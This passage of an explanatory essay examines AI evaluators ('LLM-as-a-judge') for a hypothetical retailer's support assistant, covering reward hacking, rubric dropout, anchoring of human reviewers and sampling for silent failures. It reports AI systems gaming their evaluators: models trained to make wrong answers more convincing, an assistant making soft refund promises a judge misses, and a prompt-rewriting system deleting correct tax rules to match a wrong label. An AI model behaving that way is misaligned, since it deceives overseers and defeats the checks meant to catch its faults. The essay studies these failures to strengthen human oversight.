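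The retailer's rubric has a similar weakness. An assistant trained on its four criteria could learn to recite the 30-day window and the label instructions in every reply, because it never loses marks for including them. Reply A did roughly this to the customer with the burnt hand. The retailer could give some weight to a criterion such as "leaves out instructions that don't apply to this customer", but staff would still need to set the rubric aside and read whole replies to notice what else it lacks.

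### How far the remedies work

A stronger evaluator is the most obvious remedy. In the work by Mahmoud and colleagues, it cut wrongly credited criteria to about a seventh, but it doesn't always help that much. In Zhou's maths experiment, training also made the wrong answers more convincing to a larger evaluator, which accepted 57% of them before training and 77% afterwards. When Zhou required models from three different families to agree before accepting an answer, they still accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

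Making the evaluator commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. When Zhou trained the model on these verdicts, the problem did not develop. The method requires a question with a definite answer that the evaluator can usually work out. The retailer's refund rule partly qualifies, because code can check the dates first, but a criterion about tone does not.

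Stopping training early is another option, but the training score doesn't show when to stop. In the weak runs that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, it kept rising until the end or nearly the end, long after the panel's score had peaked. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They give the model the rubric in its prompt, collect its answers, and measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. As training succeeds, the model's behaviour with the rubric and without it becomes more alike. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

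The benefit was modest in the weak medical run, where the panel's score had fallen only from a peak of 0.379 to 0.360 by step 450. The retailer also can't use the signal to detect omissions in the rubric, because the signal measures how well the model has absorbed that rubric. A model could become steadily more long-winded while the signal improves.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) makes the target less predictable by ignoring a random selection of the rubric's criteria, usually 30% to 50%, at each training step. It uses the same selection for every answer to a given question so that the answers remain comparable. If a model has learned to open every answer with a bulleted summary because the evaluator accepts this as "well organised", the summary adds nothing to its score on steps that leave out that criterion. An answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its advantage whichever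 criteria remain.

They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and checked it on other tests with a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Stronger evaluator's score | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, about half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best during training | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average over steps 400 to 600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

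Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with dropout, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Peak scores with and without dropout were close, particularly in medicine, so dropout mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training. Results for smaller models varied, and the smallest gained nothing in medicine when dropout removed half the criteria. The researchers trained each version only once.

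Criteria that overlap weaken the method. If two criteria both reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the scores further. If the retailer left out the refund criterion at random, some training steps wouldn't penalise a late promise. It would be better to keep that criterion in every step or enforce the rule outside training.

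Dropout also leaves a faulty rubric unchanged. *RubricArmor* complements it by repairing the rubric before training begins, and *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find the faults. Each of its 169 tasks asks for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. One asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents include no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on treating patients. A rubric written by a language model gave full marks on prevention for answering "0.0%". An answer that asserted this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence gave no such probability scored 36.

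Qin and colleagues had a strong model read each rubric and write the highest-scoring answer it could. They counted the rubric as exploited if that answer was dishonest and scored at least as high as an honest one. Across rubrics from eleven models, this happened in 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 especially difficult tasks, it happened in 36% to 98%, but never with rubrics based on a written statement of what the evidence did and didn't permit. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of evidence lowered their rates on the difficult tasks from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36%, and 67% to 49%.

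The exact rates are uncertain because another language model decided which answers were dishonest. Replacing that model, with the rubrics and answers unchanged, raised one rate from 33% to 76%. The test also shows what a rubric would reward, not necessarily what training would discover. Running it is still an easy precaution. The retailer could ask a strong model to write the worst reply that would get full marks, then show that reply to the lawyer. If a customer demands to know exactly why the kettle's handle came off, a criterion such as "answers the customer's question" would reward a confident guess.

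### Evaluators inside the systems they judge

An evaluator can also lose its value when nobody has trained a model directly on its scores. Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* argues this about search engines and systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Researchers validate an evaluator by showing that it ranks existing systems much as people do. Developers then build evaluators into new systems, for example to reorder search results or choose training data. This often improves the systems by human standards. But the new systems increasingly favour whatever evaluators score highly, and the original validation covered only systems without evaluators inside them. A high score may then reflect a system's access to the evaluator's preferences as much as its quality.

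Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents for a search as the top 20 results from one search method. That method would get a perfect score even if its results were flawed.

The retailer would face an extreme version of this problem if it used the same evaluator to both block replies and report on the ones it sent. In the earlier example, the evaluator passes 9,330 replies, of which 20 are bad. If it judges them again and reaches the same verdicts, it reports no failures. Its sensitivity, which was 90% on everything the assistant wrote, is therefore zero on the replies customers receive.

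The first of Dietz's four conditions for trusting an evaluator is independence, meaning that the evaluator and the system don't share a model family, prompts or training signals. The evidence that independence helps is mixed. In Fagnan's work on recommendations, an independent evaluator confirmed most of the gain, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, a panel from other families exposed the weak evaluator's errors. But avoiding self-preference is not enough. In Zhou's study, evaluators from two other families took no part in the training, yet the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for one family and from 76% to 92% for the other.

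Dietz also recommends breaking a judgement into narrow questions that people can inspect. This makes errors easier to find, as the three kinds described above show, but it doesn't prevent hacking. The models in both rubric-training studies were trained on separate criteria and still learned to exploit the evaluator.

Another condition is that the evaluation should rest on material a language model couldn't guess, such as facts that people have decided an answer must contain. Zhou's result suggests that this is too strict for some tasks, since the evaluator improved just by solving the problem itself first. The condition seems right for local requirements, because no model can guess when a customer bought a kettle or whether a ticket exists.

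The last condition is that people judge the current systems afresh in every development cycle. None of these experiments compares training with and without this, though Netflix's weekly grading found faults that its agreement figures had not shown. Dietz argues that a panel of evaluators, varied prompts and almost any other safeguard become useless as checks once developers build them into the system, which they can't do with a person who reads new replies.

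This is true of new verdicts but less so of old ones. If the retailer trains its assistant on the verdicts staff gave last month, those verdicts are no longer an independent check. Training on human feedback can also teach models to mislead the people judging them, as in research Zhou cites. Staff should therefore look up the order and the ticket as well as read the reply.

Dietz's argument draws on earlier studies and includes no new experiment, so it doesn't show how quickly an evaluator's validation goes out of date. If the evaluator helped choose a new prompt, the retailer has another reason to measure the evaluator's sensitivity again.

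### Choosing a prompt or the best draft

Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that no optimisation method is safest in every case, because the risk depends on where the evaluator's errors are. Choosing among prompts or drafts is therefore not always safer than training, even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A method that changes the outputs only slightly can still do harm if the evaluator overrates something the model already does often.

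Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs and invented probabilities and scores. A randomly chosen output has a true quality of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the evaluator overrates only rare, poor outputs, choosing the one it scores highest out of 8 raises true quality to 0.68. Choosing from 100 lowers it to 0.29, because a set that large usually includes an overrated output. If the evaluator overrates the most common poor output, choosing from only 4 lowers true quality to 0.05.

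Experiments with real models show two problems with using an evaluator to choose between drafts. One is that the evaluator may add little. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested an evaluator that chose the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The evaluator's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect choices would have achieved. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, and the correlation among answers to the same prompt was only 0.27. The evaluator also gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons. In a test with two answers per prompt, asking it to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

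*Time to REFLECT* (2026) similarly found that evaluators of research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound result from a larger set than at comparing it with one alternative at a time. The other problem is reward hacking, which Zhou also observed without any training, when choosing the best of several answers in coding and competition maths.

Prompt rewriting can go wrong in much the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report, describes systems that reviewed contracts and rewrote their own prompts to score higher. In one case, the share of explanations that the evaluator accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt told the system to use vocabulary that the evaluator rewarded. The system was no better at finding faults in contracts. In another case, a software bug had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses.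 The rewriting process deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt so that the system would agree with the label.

These observations show that a system can exploit an evaluator without any change to its weights. They come from one engineer and test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so they don't establish how often such failures occur. A lawyer who compared the old and new prompts would notice that the tax rules were missing, but an instruction to use certain terms looks harmless, so it would be easier to overlook.

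Wahi also kept some cases hidden from the rewriting process. On the largest test set, scores rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones, which suggests that the new prompt wasn't just fitted to the visible cases. But if the same evaluator grades both sets, using words it tends to score highly will raise both scores. The hidden cases need a different grader, preferably staff.

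A prompt written by hand may also make training unnecessary. When Mahmoud and colleagues put each question's rubric in the prompt, the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75. Without the rubric in its prompt, the model trained by the weak evaluator never scored above 0.38. This comparison overstates the benefit of prompting, because the rubrics often contained the answer to the question. The retailer's four criteria, however, are the same for every customer, so they can go in the prompt.

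The third premise is most likely to hold when the retailer uses the evaluator to choose between a few prompts, because the evaluator's errors have fewer chances to decide the result. Staff can grade several hundred replies from the winning prompt, including many about late returns and injuries, before it goes live. If the retailer trains the assistant instead, staff need to grade new replies from successive saved versions, and training should stop when the staff's grades stop improving, even if the evaluator's scores are still rising.

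## What human oversight gains from an AI evaluator

The fourth premise is that the responsible people keep effective control once an evaluator judges for them. There is a good case that delegating gives them more control, because without an evaluator the retailer's staff would see very little of what the assistant writes. If it takes two minutes to read a reply and its conversation, staff would need 333 hours to read 10,000 replies, while an evaluator can check them all overnight.

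An AI evaluator also helps staff decide which replies to read. The retailer's evaluator flags 670 replies, which include most of the bad ones, and staff could read those in about 22 hours.

An evaluator applies the same written criteria to every reply, whereas six support agents may each have their own idea of what counts as a refund promise. The evaluator's verdicts can still vary from one run to the next. If the lawyer changes a criterion, the retailer can rerun the evaluator on all of last month's replies, which few managers would ask their staff to do by hand. People can also dispute a written criterion much more easily than a manager's unspoken sense of what a good reply is. For example, a support agent who reads "fail any reply that promises a refund after 30 days" can ask whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery.

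AI evaluators can also keep checking a system after launch. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, argues that an audit covers a system only as it was on the day of the audit, and that users soon make requests nobody anticipated. The EU's AI Act requires risk management for high-risk systems to continue throughout their life. In Dussert's open-source tool, evaluators score live outputs against legal criteria, and the tool stops using any model that falls below a minimum. The demonstration is weaker than the argument, because the four small evaluator models agreed with the reference answers for 49 test cases only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time.

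Automated checks can also stop a bad version before customers see it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes 38 test runs on a marketing assistant over more than 20 internal releases. The checks rejected two versions, both because too few answers cited evidence. A language-model judge that read only the answers agreed little with these checks (kappa 0.13), partly because it couldn't detect slow responses or wrongly routed requests. It did find content faults that the other checks missed.

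### MagicSchool's false alarms

These benefits depend on people having time to read the flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed analysts at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and student chatbots. The company uses 21 evaluators, each looking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, giving away answers or making mathematical errors. They judge outputs afterwards, while a separate system moderates live conversations. Analysts read the flags and decide whether the product needs to change.

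A second model rechecked 140,000 failures flagged during six months of evaluations and could not confirm 94% of them. A supplier's upgrade to the judging model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to spend time establishing that only the measurement had changed.

The team made three changes:

- Sixteen of the evaluators now judge an output up to three, four or five times and flag it only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most outputs still need only about one run.
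- Each evaluator uses whichever judging model worked best for its task.
- Most rubrics now reserve a fail for clear, serious faults. For example, the old rubric for flattery could fail a response for three phrases of praise, even if it also corrected the student's work. The new one requires the flattery to dominate the response.

To measure the effect, the team invented 2,482 difficult requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer them. They also assembled 570 responses that clearly broke one of the rules, to check that the softer evaluators still caught egregious failures.

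| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 answers | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that proved correct | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |
| Egregious failures caught by the weakest evaluator | 73.3% | 100% |

The number of correct flags rose even as the total number of flags fell by 98%, probably in part because the team also tightened nine rubrics to target priority failures. The evaluator for mathematical errors, which had caught only 73.3% of its egregious cases, also moved to a different model.

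The 49% may be somewhat optimistic, because the team tuned the evaluators on the same answers it used to measure them. It also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand. The team did not test each change separately. Repeated judging alone cut flags by about 40% for three of the evaluators that look for the most serious failures, but rewriting the rubrics appears from the team's records to have mattered most. Five other evaluators, which checked whether responses followed long sets of instructions, still flagged 2% to 21% of the answers. Rohlfs and colleagues now think each important instruction should have its own evaluator, which fits the COPAL finding that an evaluator does badly when given a company's whole list of policies.

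The retailer could carefully copy some of this. If its evaluator catches 90% of bad replies in a single run and errors are independent, requiring three failing runs would reduce that to 73%. Repeated errors are usually correlated, so both this loss and the reduction in false alarms would be smaller. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this trade-off because their evaluators only inform product decisions, and they consider the rule unsuitable for moderating live conversations. Requiring a fault to dominate the whole response would also be a mistake for refunds, since one sentence is enough to promise one. MagicSchool didn't use that requirement for its most serious category of failures.

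### What a test with egregious failures can establish

The 570 egregious cases are useful for catching bad changes to an evaluator. In one of them, a student writes "I can't take this anymore" alongside a question about schoolwork, and the AI answers only the question. When the evaluator passed that response under a proposed rubric for student safety, the team rejected the rubric.

The evaluators may still miss serious failures in real use, even though they caught all 570 in the test. The number of cases per evaluator ranged from 12 to 79. An evaluator that catches 12 out of 12 could have a true catch rate as low as 73.5% on cases of that kind, and one that catches 79 out of 79 could have a rate as low as 95.4%. The test was also partly circular, because the team kept a case only if several language models, as well as people, agreed that it was a failure. They dropped borderline cases, which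 are the ones an evaluator is most likely to miss.

Suppose the retailer's staff write 60 blunt promises of a late refund, such as "We'll refund you", to test the evaluator, and it catches all of them. The evaluator in the earlier example of reward hacking would also have caught all 60, although it missed every soft promise that the assistant had learned to make. An evaluator can therefore get a perfect result on this test and still miss every violation that customers receive. Staff can find those violations only by reading replies that the evaluator passed or by following up customers' complaints.

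### Estimating the true failure rate

Reading a sample of replies also lets staff estimate how often the assistant fails. The retailer's evaluator flags 6.7% of replies, and the correction described earlier turns this into 2%:

(0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI evaluators the same formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. When failures are rare, the result is very sensitive to the evaluator's specificity. If the true specificity is 94% instead of 95%, the failure rate is 0.8%, and if it is 96%, the failure rate is 3.1%. Each percentage point of specificity changes the number of false alarms among 9,800 acceptable replies by 98, which is about half the number of bad replies. An error in sensitivity matters much less. Raising or lowering it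 by ten points gives a failure rate of 1.8% or 2.3%, respectively.

Staff would have to grade 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 1,800 compliant replies to know the specificity to within one point with 95% confidence. They could learn the failure rate itself to within one point by grading about 750 random replies, without using the evaluator.

Measuring the error rates once and reusing them every month would make the correction more attractive to the retailer, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the results can be badly wrong when the outputs come from a different model. Suppose a new assistant breaks the rules in only 1% of replies, but its chattier style lowers the evaluator's specificity to 93%. The evaluator then flags 7.8% of replies, and correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimate of 3.3%. The retailer would conclude that the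 new assistant is worse, although it breaks the rules half as often as the old one.

Fiedler found a similar reversal with real models. On biology questions, applying the same error rates to two models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1, the number the formula divides by, separately for each model. When this number is small, the correction greatly magnifies any error. With Mistral Large as the evaluator, the number was 0.09 for one model's biology answers and 0.38 for the other's. The retailer's 0.85 is good by comparison, so the retailer's difficulty comes mainly from how rare the failures are.

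Prediction-powered inference avoids having to assume that old error rates still apply. Staff grade a new random sample, and the evaluator's verdicts on all the replies help to correct for an unlucky draw:

estimate = h + λ(F − f)

Here h is the share of the sample that staff fail, f is the share of the sample that the evaluator flags, and F is the share of all replies that it flags. The weight λ controls how much the evaluator's verdicts count.

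Suppose staff grade 600 replies and fail 15 of them, or 2.5%. The evaluator flagged 8% of the sample but only 6.7% of all replies, so the sample probably contains slightly too many bad ones. The best weight (λ) for this evaluator is about 0.27, because only 27% of its flags are correct and almost none of the replies it passes are bad. The estimate is then 2.5% + 0.27 × (6.7% − 8%), or about 2.1%. Choosing λ this way is a later refinement called PPI++. The original method sets λ to 1, which would give 1.2% here. With this evaluator, setting λ to 1 generally gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the evaluator.

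A poor evaluator doesn't bias this estimate as long as staff choose the sample at random, but it doesn't save them much work either. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how much. Let n* be the number of human reviews needed without an evaluator, and N the number of outputs the evaluator judges. R² is the squared correlation between human ratings and the ratings predicted from the evaluator's verdicts, so it is 0 for a useless evaluator and 1 for a perfect one. Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of human reviews needed with the evaluator's help:

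n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

If a study would need 200 human reviews without the evaluator and R² is 0.7, having the evaluator judge 2,000 outputs cuts that number to 65. Judging more outputs brings little further benefit, because the number cannot fall below 200 × (1 − R²), or 60. If R² is 0.1 and the study would otherwise need 100 human reviews, increasing the number of outputs the evaluator judges from 200 to 400 saves only three human reviews.

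The retailer's evaluator agrees with staff on 94.9% of replies, but its R² is only about 0.23 because bad replies are rare and most of its flags are wrong. Despite the high agreement, the evaluator would only reduce the number of human reviews from 750 to about 590.

Kim also recommends reviewing more of the kinds of outputs for which the evaluator predicts people's ratings poorly. In one example with two groups of 500 outputs, R² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The plan with the fewest reviews takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total, compared with about 101 if people review both groups at the same rate.

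The retailer can gain more by grading a larger share of the flagged replies than of the unflagged ones. If staff grade 200 flagged and 400 unflagged replies and weight each group's results by its true size, the margin of error is roughly 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for 600 replies chosen at random from all replies. The 0.6 figure is approximate because staff would expect only about one bad reply among the 400 unflagged ones and might find none.

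All these methods treat human grades as correct. Kim's calculation also needs an estimate of R² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the retailer will plan too few reviews.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

Staff can't tell from an estimated failure rate which verdicts to trust. One option is to accept the evaluator's high-confidence verdicts and have people judge the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides a statistical guarantee for this arrangement.

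Suppose a company wants the AI verdicts it accepts to match human judgments at least 90% of the time. People first judge about 500 cases. The software then sets a very high confidence threshold, counts how often the evaluator disagrees with people on cases where its confidence is above the threshold, and calculates a cautious upper limit for the true disagreement rate. It lowers the threshold step by step as long as that limit stays at or below 10%. In the experiments, this procedure had a 90% chance of choosing a threshold that met the target.

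An evaluator's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether people will agree with its judgement. Even GPT-4-turbo greatly overestimated how often they would. Jung and colleagues instead measured confidence by having a model judge each case five times, each time with a different set of human judgements as examples, and checking how strongly the results agreed. To save money, they started with a small model and moved to a larger one only when the small one's confidence was low. All the tests involved predicting which of two texts people preferred.

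| Task | Target agreement | Cases the evaluators decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

By comparison, accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on summaries whenever it was at least 90% confident met the target in only 42% of runs. The cases the evaluators left undecided were also harder for people, who agreed with one another less often on them (82% against 90%).

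At these rates, people would still have to judge roughly 2,200 to 4,400 of every 10,000 cases. The models are old, so current ones could probably decide more. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the 500 that people judged. It still held when the researchers set the threshold using answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. But those chatbots had not been trained to score well with the evaluator, so the result gives a retailer little reason to expect the guarantee to hold if it trains its assistant on the evaluator's scores.

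The guarantee covers the average verdict, which is a more basic problem for the retailer. An evaluator that confidently passes every reply agrees with staff 98% of the time. It would meet a 95% target without sending any replies to people, but it would miss every bad one. The retailer needs a separate target for passes, such as no more than one bad reply in 1,000, and probably another for each serious criterion. Checking a target that strict takes thousands of human grades.

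In the later paper *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), an evaluator checks answers to factual questions and searches the web if it isn't confident enough. If it is still unsure, it gives no verdict and marks the case for human review. No people took part in the experiments. On a set of real search questions, with an allowed error rate of 20%, searching raised the share of cases that one small model could decide from 7% to 82%.

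The results were much worse with stricter targets. When Badshah and colleagues allowed an error rate of only 5%, no evaluator decided more than 21% of cases on any of the four question sets, and many decided none. These were small open models, so a stronger one should do better. Searching the web also made the evaluator less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. The retailer's evaluator would look up the order date or the ticket instead, which should settle many uncertain cases more reliably.

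People could also use disagreement between evaluators to choose which cases to review. Dussert proposes this for legal criteria because a split verdict may reveal an unclear rule, but has not yet tested it. This method would miss any error that all the evaluators share. The evidence for using confidence is better. Researchers at Google DeepMind had people and an AI check facts in AI outputs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports that using the AI's confidence to combine the two sets of ratings worked better than relying on either alone.

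### Whether people find more flaws with AI criticism

Once a case reaches a person, an evaluator can still help by pointing out possible flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an early experiment in which people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who did not.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise other models' answers, and tested it on code in 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared it with contractors who typically had five years' experience of Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had deliberately inserted than these reviewers did. Contractors who started from its draft wrote more comprehensive reviews than those working alone.

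These joint reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented or trivial faults. Contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly filtered its criticism. This filtering helps the retailer, whose evaluator raises far more false alarms than real ones. But a reviewer who mostly deletes comments will catch few of the faults that the model missed.

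CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem and a second person reviewed the answer with its criticism, that person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people rerated "flawless" answers without criticism, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison mixes two effects, because CriticGPT selected the answers in the first group and its criticism directed reviewers to possible problems. In about three quarters of the cases it flagged, people did not confirm a serious problem. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the code in the study was short and that the contractors were not the best available reviewers.

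People can sometimes improve on a model's judgement even when they are worse at the task itself. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered exam questions less accurately than the models did. But when they reviewed a small model's answers to maths questions from China's university entrance exam, they reached 53% accuracy, compared with the model's 46%, and they reached 56% when they reviewed its criticism of an answer instead. In an English exam with a larger model, reviewing criticism took about 15 minutes, compared with 22 for answering from scratch. Exam questions have definite answers, so these gains may not carry over to a criterion such as "apologises suitably".

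Scientific peer review is closer to that kind of judgement, and human reviewers could use help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper. It also describes a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. According to *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), feedback from a model led reviewers in that study to revise their reports and engage more deeply with authors' responses. This is good evidence that reviewers used the feedback, but not that they found more flaws in the papers.

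In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers found problems that people had missed, but they made too much of minor issues and raised many of the same criticisms as one another. A second AI reviewer may therefore add less than a second person would. One scientist thought the AI reviewers were very good on technical matters, while human reviewers made points that could come only from years of experience.

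The way a system presents its help also affects how much people trust it. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, an AI assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only the search results and evidence. For a suspected refund promise, the retailer's review screen could therefore show the reply, the order date and the relevant line of the policy first, and hide the evaluator's verdict until the reviewer has reached their own.

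## What human oversight loses when judgement is delegated

Hiding the evaluator's verdict until a reviewer has reached her own protects her from anchoring, in which seeing a verdict first sways a person's judgement. The retailer's staff could also lose control in other ways while still appearing to be in charge. They may never see the bad replies that the evaluator passes, lose the skill to judge replies themselves, or have to answer for verdicts that no person made.

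### Anchoring

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's judgements depend on when they see an AI system's verdict. In Spain, 150 people read three criminal cases with witness statements and judged whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also assessed each case. It was right about the first two but contradicted all the witnesses in the third. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it.

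| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People's judgements were far better when they hadn't seen the wrong assessment. But judging first gave them little lasting protection. After they saw it, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, and the remaining difference between the groups could be due to chance.

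Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's answer, while about 45% settled on "medium", which matched neither the AI nor the witnesses. A reviewer at the retailer might similarly see that the AI had passed a reply she would have failed, and call the reply borderline.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, used clearer witness statements and a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw it first. The AI was wrong in three cases, and only about 30% of each group judged all three correctly after seeing its assessments.

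The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake. Professionals might resist better, but there is some reason to doubt it. Agudo and colleagues cite figures for RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 recurring problems with using language models as evaluators. One is the "Rubber-Stamp Effect", in which people approve a model's verdicts without scrutiny, especially as they tire of a repetitive task. Dietz's account for practitioners, *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* (University of New Hampshire), cites experiments by Agudo and colleagues as evidence that people usually agree blindly with a wrong verdict. That overstates the result, since only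 one in six did so in the first experiment. However, people's corrections can become misleading even when they don't agree blindly.

### Why anchored corrections spoil the test data

Companies often use reviewers' corrections to measure an evaluator's accuracy, or add them to its prompt as examples. Suppose the retailer's staff check all 10,000 replies with the evaluator's verdicts on the screen. Without seeing the verdicts, they would disagree with all 510 of its errors (490 false alarms and 20 misses). With the verdicts in view, they correct only half of the false alarms and half of the misses.

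| | Staff judge alone | Staff correct displayed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the evaluator | 94.9% | 97.5% |
| Precision | 27% | 63% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 98% |
| Apparent failure rate | 2% | 4.4% |

The evaluator now looks much better, although nobody has improved it. The records also list 245 acceptable replies as violations, so tuning the evaluator on those records will reinforce its own mistakes.

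*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found this effect in an experiment with 410 people. Participants labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, and others saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

People adopted so many of the suggestions that the overall mix of labels changed significantly. When the researchers used those labels to test language models, the models' measured performance also rose significantly. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result, because people failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without. The effect is probably smaller for a criterion like "states the 30-day window", which leaves less room for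 interpretation than the themes in this study.

The best remedy is for people to judge first, and for the software to save their judgement before showing them anything else. Only these saved judgements should count when the retailer tests its evaluator. If the evaluator disagrees, a third person can decide, as Agudo and colleagues recommend. A second AI evaluator would need the same protection, because Kapetanovic and colleagues found that earlier scores influence AI evaluators too.

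Hiding the evaluator's verdict doesn't help much if staff read only flagged replies, because they can infer the verdict. The retailer could mix in about as many passed replies, so that staff can't tell which ones were flagged.

In some workplaces reviewers have to see the AI evaluator's verdict, perhaps because they have only seconds for each case. Dietz and colleagues suggest planting wrong verdicts and rewarding reviewers who catch them. If the retailer's reviewers approve 5 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing between 9% and 49% of errors of that kind. The retailer should plant wrong verdicts only on replies that customers have already received, and delete those verdicts from its records afterwards.

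### Failures that nobody reads

If staff read only the 670 flagged replies, they miss the 20 bad ones among the 9,330 that the evaluator passed, and the dashboard gives them no reason to look. The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* calls this kind of failure silent, because an evaluator with the same blind spots as the model it judges gives reassuringly high scores.

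The criteria also stop developing, because criteria drift depends on people seeing new kinds of failure. Staff are unlikely to notice they need a rule against blaming the customer if they read only replies that broke an existing rule. Netflix's weekly grading found new faults partly because people also read explanations the evaluator had passed.

Staff can deal with both problems by reading a random sample of passed replies, but a small sample is likely to miss rare failures. With 20 bad replies among 9,330, a sample of 100 has only about a 19% chance of including one. If staff read 100 every month and the numbers stay the same, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one within a year. To have a 95% chance in a single month, they would need to read about 1,300 replies, which takes 43 hours at two minutes each.

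The same sample of 100 is much more useful if the evaluator has stopped working. In the earlier example of reward hacking, training left 300 soft refund promises among 9,515 passed replies. A random sample of 100 would include about three of them on average, and at least one about 96% of the time. Just over three hours of reading a month would therefore probably reveal a problem that looked like an improvement on the dashboard.

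Staff can find more failures by checking the replies where failures are most likely. If 500 of the replies the evaluator passed are about late returns, and these include all 20 bad ones, a random sample of 100 from that group has about a 99% chance of including at least one bad reply. But this works only for faults that staff already suspect, so part of the sample should remain random.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

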